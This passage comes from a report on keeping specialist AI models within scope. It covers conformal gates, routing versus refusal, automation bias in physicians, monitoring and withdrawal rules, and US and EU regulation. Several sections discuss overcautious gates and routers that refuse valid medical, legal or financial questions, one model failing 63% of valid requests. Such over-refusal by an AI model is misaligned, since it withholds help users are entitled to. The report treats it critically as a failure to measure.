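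Some of the misses in the news test were reasonable. When the scope was business news, the technology stories the gate accepted most confidently included reports on Intel's profits and a computer maker's losses. These stories fit both categories, just as a question about a heart drug in pregnancy fits both cardiology and obstetrics. A better gate can't settle what the assistant should do with such questions, so the developer must decide.

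### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold limits how many valid questions a gate turns away. Suppose the hospital is willing to lose 5% of them. It scores 199 in-scope questions that played no part in building the gate, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the 190th. If a new in-scope question comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible places in the order. The gate rejects it only if it lands in the top ten, so the chance is 10/200, or 5%. Li and colleagues state a slightly looser limit for SCOPE,

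$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{in scope})\le\varepsilon+\frac{1}{M+1}$$

where *ε* is the chosen budget and *M* is the number of calibration questions.

This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the gate is. A gate that gave random scores would meet it while catching only about 5% of outside questions. The limit is also an average across all users, so if nurses ask a tenth of the questions, the gate could reject 32% of theirs and 2% of everyone else's and remain at 5% overall.

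The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and future in-scope questions behave like random draws from the same pool. That assumption fails if the calibration questions come from consultants and a new group of users phrases questions differently.

Li and colleagues tested SCOPE on six kinds of boundary with a budget of 5%. The table gives the results for the logistic readout.

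| In-scope material | Material tested against it | AUC | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation texts | 1.00 | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 0.75 | 40% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds of banking request | 0.45 | 4% |
| The same 38 kinds | Reworded versions of them | 0.60 | 13% |
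| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% |

The fourth row comes closest to testing adjacent questions. A bank's assistant supports some kinds of customer request and should turn away others that sound similar. The gate turned away only 4% of the requests it should have, no more than the share of valid requests it could be expected to reject. In another comparison on requests from the same collection, SCOPE had an AUC of 0.96. Li and colleagues don't reconcile the two results, so a bank should run its own test rather than assume either result.

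A readout that measures how far a question's activations lie from those of typical in-scope questions caught more of the unsupported banking requests (18%), but it also rejected every reworded request in the fifth row. Those requests meant the same as supported ones, so for a bank these would all be wrongful refusals, despite the 5% budget for such errors. The conformal guarantee didn't apply because another language model had reworded the requests, so they no longer came from the same distribution as the calibration requests.

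SCOPE also includes a running test of whether a stream of questions has moved outside the scope. With its default settings, and ignoring the small 1/(*M* + 1) term, each rejected question multiplies a running total by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each accepted one multiplies it by 0.70/0.95, about 0.74. The total starts at 1, so three rejections in a row take it to 216. If the true rejection rate stays within the budget, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. A hospital could use the test to notice when a new department is asking different questions, provided the gate can detect them. On the unsupported banking requests, the test flagged only about 1% of streams.

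### A gate on real medical specialists

*Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested a conformal gate on two specialist models built from Llama 2, EYE-LLaMA for eye care and MentaLLaMA for mental health. The out-of-scope questions were about other medical topics. On these questions, EYE-LLaMA mostly hallucinated, and MentaLLaMA tended to relate its answers to mental health.

The gate switches off the most active units in one of the model's layers, five at a time, until the answer changes. The researchers expected answers to in-scope questions to survive more of this damage. For each new question, the gate computes

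$$p=\frac{k+1}{M+1}$$

where *M* is the number of in-scope calibration questions and *k* is the number whose answers were at least as fragile as the new one. A small *p* means that the answer is unusually fragile, and the gate flags the question. It combines the results from three layers.

For EYE-LLaMA, AUC was 0.83 on questions about COVID-19 research and 0.91 on examination questions from medical subjects other than eye care. For MentaLLaMA, it was 0.95 and 0.96, respectively. These figures are encouraging for questions within medicine, and far better than SCOPE's on the unsupported banking requests.

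Question format may explain part of the result. Gupta and colleagues found that answers to multiple-choice questions changed more easily than answers to other questions. All the examination questions were multiple-choice, whereas the eye-care questions came in a mixture of formats. MentaLLaMA's in-scope material came from social media posts, which are very different from questions about scientific articles. A fairer test would use the same format inside and outside the scope.

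The gate kept false alarms within the chosen limit for EYE-LLaMA, but for MentaLLaMA they exceeded some of the higher limits. The gate is also slow, because a single question can require 15 or more extra answers, and a second language model has to compare each with the original.

### When live questions differ from the calibration set

Conformal methods can also put a threshold on answers. On a multiple-choice question, the model returns every option that passes the threshold, and this set contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that this guarantee also fails when live questions come from a different domain. The sets are then often too small and miss the right answer more than promised.

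Their remedy gives more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble live ones. Software converts all the questions into vectors, and a classifier learns to distinguish the two groups. If it gives a calibration question a probability *q* of being live, the question's weight is

$$w=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{calibration}}}{n_{\text{live}}}$$

where the *n*s are the numbers of questions in the two groups. The method needs live questions but not their answers. On MMLU, it kept the promised coverage more reliably than the standard method. It can't make up for a calibration set with no relevant questions, however. If a hospital calibrates only on heart failure, none of its marked questions will say much about pregnancy, whatever weight they get.

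Another approach keeps adjusting the threshold as feedback on the answers arrives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) reports that its method kept errors close to the target when the questions changed from general knowledge to medicine, though it lost some efficiency. A hospital using this approach would need prompt feedback on the answers, which is hardest to get when a question falls outside its own specialists' field.

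### Counting errors under each design

A router needs somewhere better to send the questions the gate rejects. Šléher and colleagues (2025) mention stronger models and people as possible destinations, but their benchmark measures only whether each question goes to the right profession. Any improvement in the final answers depends on how often each model is wrong on each kind of question.

As an invented example, suppose a hospital's assistant receives 1,000 questions.

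| | In-domain | Adjacent | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| Specialist's error rate | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| General model's error rate | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Share the gate turns away | 5% | 60% | 98% |

The specialist alone would make 40 + 30 + 15 = 85 errors, and the general model alone would make 64 + 15 + 2.5, or about 82. The total is therefore almost the same whichever model answers all the questions.

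The gate rejects 40 in-domain, 90 adjacent and 49 remote questions, 179 in all. The adjacent and remote rejections total 139, so its precision is 139/179, or 78%, and its recall is 139/200, or 70%. The specialist answers the other 821. If its error rate within each group is the same for accepted and rejected questions, it gets about 50 wrong (38 in-domain, 12 adjacent and 0.3 remote). If the router sends the 179 rejected questions to the general model, that model adds about 15 errors (3.2 in-domain, 9 adjacent and 2.45 remote), for a total of about 65.

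| Design | Wrong answers | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 85 | 915 | 0 |
| General model alone | 82 | 918 | 0 |
| Gate, then refusal | 50 | 771 | 179 |
| Gate, then general model | 65 | 935 | 0 |

Refusal gives the fewest wrong answers, avoiding about 35 errors compared with the specialist alone, but it also withholds about 144 right answers. Rerouting gives the most right answers because it avoids 20 errors without withholding any answers.

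More than half of rerouting's benefit comes from the 50 remote questions, which are the easiest for a gate to catch. If the gate caught only 4% of adjacent questions, as SCOPE did with the unsupported banking requests, rerouting would leave about 73 errors instead of 65. Refusal would leave about 67 errors instead of 50, and 29 of the 67 would be on adjacent questions. A vendor that tested this gate only on remote questions could truthfully report that it catches 98% of them.

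### What a refusal costs the user

Whether to refuse or reroute depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues apply to guessing works here too: a right answer earns one point, a refusal none, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. The general model would get about 164 of the 179 rejected questions right and 15 wrong, so rerouting is better than refusing when

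$$164.35-14.65L>0$$

or when *L* is below about 11. For adjacent questions alone, where the general model is right 90% of the time, the limit is 9. A hospital might accept that risk for a question about billing codes and refuse one about a drug dose.

This calculation counts no harm from a refusal, but refusals often do harm. If a gate blocks the whole question about lisinopril in pregnancy, the user doesn't get the urgent warning to stop the drug or the advice about a replacement. It would be safer for the assistant to give the warning and refer the rest of the question to a perinatal pharmacist.

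Some users will take a refused question to a public chatbot. If every user did so, and the chatbot made errors at the same rates as the general model in the example, the total number of wrong answers would rise from 50 to 65, the same as with rerouting. A count of errors inside the product would still be 50. The users would also lose time, and the hospital would have no record of what they were told.

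Refusals may also affect some users and questions more than others. Šléher and colleagues (2026) warn that a router that rejects too much denies people legal, financial or medical help, especially when a valid question shares words with sensitive material. They say that Granite 4 Tiny and Mistral 7B would both block most valid requests without better prompts. Their figures support this only for Granite, which failed on 63% of valid questions, compared with 30% for Mistral. Either rate would be unacceptable in a hospital. Testers should report wrongful refusals by user role, language and topic, because an average can hide a group whose valid questions the router nearly always rejects.

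The 17.9% refusal rate in the invented example is realistic, since UpToDate declined 19% of the queries in the NYU comparison.

### When each design wins

A scope instruction may be enough if the product runs on a leading general model and most out-of-scope questions are far from its specialty. A small specialist model needs a separate gate. A text classifier is the easiest to add to a closed product, because it needs only the question. It works best when the professions use different vocabularies. A classifier that relies only on wording will struggle with a follow-up such as "And if she's pregnant?" unless it also receives the earlier turns. An activation gate suits a hospital that runs its own model, but results near the boundary are mixed, so the hospital would need to test it on adjacent questions before installing it.

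Rerouting works better than refusal when the general model is clearly better on the rejected questions and the hospital is allowed to use its answers. An overcautious gate also does less harm with rerouting. In the invented example, each in-domain question sent to the general model by mistake adds 0.03 errors on average, while each adjacent question sent there prevents 0.10. The gate could therefore misdirect three in-domain questions for every adjacent one it caught and still reduce errors slightly. Refusing those three in-domain questions would lose almost three correct answers.

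A general model alone can be better if users mostly ask questions outside the specialty. If the 1,000 questions included 400 in-domain and 550 adjacent ones, the general model alone would make about 90 errors. The specialist with rerouting would make about 100, because the gate would let through 220 of the adjacent questions.

Refusing is the better choice when a wrong answer could do serious harm or when the product has no authority to answer, as with the regulated software that Zhou describes. Rerouting the question to another model in the same product wouldn't give the product that authority. Sending the question to a person avoids some of these problems but takes staff time. In the example, staff would receive 179 of every 1,000 questions, including 40 that the specialist model was meant to handle.

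## Human checks, monitoring and rules in professional use

Some adjacent questions will get past any gate, and the specialist model will answer some of them wrongly. The checks around the model determine whether those answers reach a patient, a court or a client. These checks start with what the user sees before typing a question.

### The declared intended use

A notice such as "For questions about adult heart disease" is the easiest safeguard to add. It works only if users recognise when their question is outside the stated scope, and a doctor who asks about lisinopril in pregnancy may reasonably think the notice covers the question because lisinopril is a heart drug. The notice also does not change the model's confidence. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange describes models giving fluent advice on patients whose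 circumstances their training had not covered, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case.

In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observes that a general disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer any less of an instruction. The law firm Hall Render summarises the paper in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The FDA also asks how to assess tools used by generalists rather than specialists, and conversations that begin with information and drift towards recommendations. In both situations, users can go beyond a tool's intended use without noticing.

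### Source links and quotations

Source links let readers check an answer without relying on the model's confidence, so they can expose fabrications equally easily whether the model sounds confident or hesitant. Software can confirm that a source exists and that a quotation matches its text. In *United States v. Farris*, the appeal in which a lawyer used CoCounsel, a text search would have found the false quotations, but someone had to read *Washington* to find that its ruling was misreported.

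Citation checks miss omissions, because advice the model never gave has no citation to check. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in the *NOHARM* test. If the cardiology assistant correctly says to stop lisinopril but doesn't suggest a replacement, every citation in its answer can still be valid.

### Displayed confidence

A trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gives some evidence that showing a model's confidence helps. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. They deliberately put a serious error in the advice for three of the cases.

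Physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, which was meant to set their expectations. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw only ChatGPT's advice (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

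The interval is wide enough to include a very small benefit, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The trial also tested a favourable situation, because other models have a good chance of detecting an error that someone has deliberately inserted. They may be much worse at detecting an error they would have made themselves, and such shared errors are a real danger when an adjacent question is hard for all of them. If the other models missed the error, the light would be green beside a wrong answer. Lange similarly objects to using AI to check AI, warning that the field could end up "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them".

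The traffic light also did not show the model's own confidence. A hospital that instead displays its specialist model's stated confidence percentages should first check their AUC on questions adjacent to the model's specialty.

Another option is to have the model ask for missing information. Lange and colleagues built a framework called BODHI that encourages models to seek context and hedge. With it, the share of cases in which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question rose from less than 8% to 97%, and another model's share rose from zero to about 74%. They have tested it only on written cases.

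### Professional review

Calibration arguably matters less when a professional reviews every answer. The doctor or lawyer makes the decision, knows things about the patient or client that the model doesn't, and can look up anything doubtful. A thorough review catches a wrong answer whether the model stated 60% or 99% confidence. Imperfect advice can also be much better than none. Managed Healthcare Executive describes a trial in Pakistan in which 58 physicians worked through six cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, against 42.6% for those using conventional resources alone.

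However, the same trial gives a reason to doubt the reviewers. On average, the model alone scored higher than the physicians who used it, though the physicians with the model did better in about a third of cases.

A second trial in Pakistan directly tested whether physicians catch wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial ran from June to August 2025 and randomly assigned physicians to error-free or erroneous recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. Patel, who writes the healthcare newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that physicians scored 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% when the advice on three of the six cases contained errors. Accuracy on the leading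 diagnosis fell further, by 18.3 points.

The average understates the harm on the three cases with wrong advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 points. These physicians had training and could ignore the model or reject its advice, which is roughly what a hospital means when it promises that a clinician will review every answer. But the trial was small and its cases were fictitious. It also had no group working without AI, so it shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better with none.

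For lawyers, the evidence comes mostly from court cases. In *Farris*, the false quotations survived six hours of revision.

Human review is probably weakest on questions from neighbouring specialties, because reviewers may lack the experience to spot errors there. For example, a cardiologist who would recognise a wrong dose for heart failure may not recognise one for a pregnant patient.

An invented example shows how calibration and review interact. Suppose an assistant gives 150 adjacent answers and 30 are wrong. If doctors catch 80% of errors regardless of the stated confidence, 6 get through. Suppose instead that they catch 80% of the hesitant errors but only 30% of the confident ones. If 24 of the 30 errors are confident, the number that get through is

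$$24\times0.7+6\times0.2=18$$

With a better-calibrated model that was confident in only 6 of its 30 errors, 6 × 0.7 + 24 × 0.2 = 9 errors would reach patients. Poor calibration doubles that number, even though the model is just as accurate and the doctors are just as careful. Calibration would stop mattering only if professionals checked confident answers as carefully as hesitant ones, and few busy people do. As Lange says, disagreeing with a fluent system takes a lot of mental effort, "especially in a busy shift".

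### Logs and incident reports

Incident reports contain only the errors that somebody noticed. If a doctor accepts a confident wrong answer and nothing obviously bad follows, nobody files a report. A fall in reports after the first few months can mean either that the assistant has improved or that its users have stopped checking its answers.

A hospital therefore also needs to review a random sample of answers that nobody complained about. If a share *r* of answers contains a serious error, the sample size that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one is

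$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

or roughly 3/*r*. For an error rate of 2%, that means 149 answers. The reviewers should have the right specialty for the question, and should mark the answer before they see its stated confidence.

Reviewers can't tell from the final text alone whether an error came from the search, the model or a vendor's update. Logs therefore have to keep each question with its earlier turns, the answer, its confidence and the retrieved passages. They should also record the user's role, the model and prompt versions, and whether the professional changed the answer before using it.

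### Monitoring changes in the questions

A model that passed its release test can become unreliable because its users change. If a hospital opens its cardiology assistant to the maternity ward, the share of pregnancy questions will rise even though the model is the same. Monitoring should repeat the release test at fixed intervals:

1. Draw a random sample of questions from the logs and grade their distance from the original written scope, as at release.
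2. Compare the mix with the one at release, both overall and by user role, since a new department can disappear into the average.
3. Repeat the calibration test on fresh adjacent questions.
4. Run the base model on the same questions. If both models have got worse, the questions have probably become harder.

The hospital should also rerun a fixed, private set of questions after every update, as Zhou recommends for scope tests. Because those questions stay the same, a drop in the results suggests a problem with the system. With fresh questions, the drop could come from the questions themselves. However, the fixed set can't detect a change in what users ask.

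*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software through the FDA, describes similar ideas in the agency's discussion paper. These include repeating the pre-release benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for drift. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before launch covers one version of a model and one set of patients. That is true, but monitoring finds an error only after a real user has received it. Developers have little excuse for not testing, before release, adjacent questions they can easily foresee, such as whether a heart drug is safe in pregnancy.

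### An example of a withdrawal rule

The organisation should decide before launch which results will lead it to restrict or withdraw the system. Otherwise, the people who chose the product will have to judge bad results after colleagues have come to depend on it. A hospital's rule might look like this:

| Check | At release | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month, grade 400 random questions | 15% adjacent | 80 or more adjacent (20%) | Repeat the full calibration test within two weeks |
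| Each quarter, mark 200 adjacent answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 | 5% wrong | 18 or more wrong | Send adjacent questions to a pharmacist or specialist |
| The same quarterly check | 5% wrong | 30 or more wrong | Switch the assistant off until it passes a new test |

One error that contributes to serious harm should also switch the assistant off while the hospital investigates.

The trigger of 18 errors allows for chance variation. If the true error rate among confident adjacent answers stayed at 5%, the assistant would reach the trigger in only about 1% of quarters. If the rate rose to 12%, the check would catch the change about nine times in ten. With a trigger of 11, in about four quarters out of ten the hospital would restrict an assistant whose true error rate was still 5%, and staff would soon learn to ignore the rule.

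If 15% of questions are adjacent and the assistant answers half of those with a confidence of 0.95 or more, the hospital needs about 2,700 logged questions to find 200 answers to mark for the quarterly check. A smaller clinic could pool several quarters or share the work with other clinics that use the same version. The restriction depends on a gate that recognises adjacent questions. If the gate misses many of them, the hospital should switch the assistant off instead of restricting it.

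### Medical rules in the United States

US law requires much less than this. It does not treat decision-support software as a medical device if the software meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as test results or guidelines. It must support recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

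To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended users and patient population. It should also summarise the validation studies, so that a clinician can see where performance is untested or highly variable. The recommendation doesn't include testing adjacent questions to fill those gaps, and the guidance isn't legally binding.

The FDA lists alerts about drug contraindications, based on current labelling, among its examples of software that can fall outside device regulation. A warning about lisinopril in pregnancy would probably qualify if the product met all four conditions, so a hospital can't assume that the FDA has reviewed how well the assistant handles such questions.

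The exclusion assumes that clinicians actually review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA recognises automation bias, and treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the 2022 guidance excluded urgent decisions under the third condition instead. But the opportunity to review an answer does not guarantee that a clinician will catch an error. In the trial with erroneous advice, physicians worked on written cases with no patient in danger, and the wrong advice still lowered their scores.

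The August discussion paper comes much closer to requiring tests outside the intended use. Innolitics lists ten things the FDA proposes to benchmark. One is whether a system stays within its scope under adversarial prompts and in conversations that gradually move outside it. Excessive refusal also counts as a failure. Another is calibration, where false confidence on contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure. A developer would test the finished product as people will use it, rather than the language model alone.

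The FDA describes *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as for discussion only, with no proposed or final expectations for evidence. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices, and that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the makers of these tools to be accountable for their safety, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The makers are best placed to test the tools before release, but only the hospital sees what its own staff ask.

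### European rules on intended purpose

The EU has no close equivalent of the American exclusion. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment decisions for individual patients, even when a doctor can review its reasoning.

The AI Act, as published in 2024, also requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of the intended purpose. Adjacent questions that users predictably ask could well count as such misuse, which makes this requirement the strongest legal basis among these rules for examining them. However, the Act's testing provisions refer to measures suited to the intended purpose and don't prescribe a calibration test on questions outside it.

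These duties aren't yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, an amendment postponed the rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III until 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management.

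Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a business that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations. Assessing individuals' creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, so a bank that bought a model to read company accounts could take on those obligations if it began using the model to assess personal loan applicants.

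### Lawyers' duty to verify

Rules for lawyers mostly govern their conduct, whatever tools they use. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A false citation can breach that duty whether it came from a chatbot, a specialist product or a junior colleague.

The American Bar Association advised lawyers in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) to understand the limits of generative AI tools and to verify their output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

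Relying on past experience with a tool is sensible for familiar work but risky on adjacent questions, since good results on New York contracts are a poor guide to the tool's answers on German leases. The duty to verify applies to both, but it doesn't require the firm to test the tool on either.

### Banks and model risk

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) addresses use outside the intended purpose more directly than the medical guidance does. It warns that such use adds uncertainty, and that even a sound model can carry high risk when a bank misapplies it. When a bank extends a model to a new use, good practice is to consider further analysis of that use and its limitations, and to review existing controls. Monitoring should account for changes in products,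 clients and market conditions. The same principles apply to vendor models.

But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. It covers a traditional credit-scoring model but not a language model that invents a revenue figure. Banks must rely on their own risk management for such tools, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described a request for information on generative AI as still planned.

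A bank can still apply the principle voluntarily. If it finds from its logs that staff regularly ask an accounts model about insurance or tax, it can treat that as a new use, test the model on those questions, and restrict them until it has the results.
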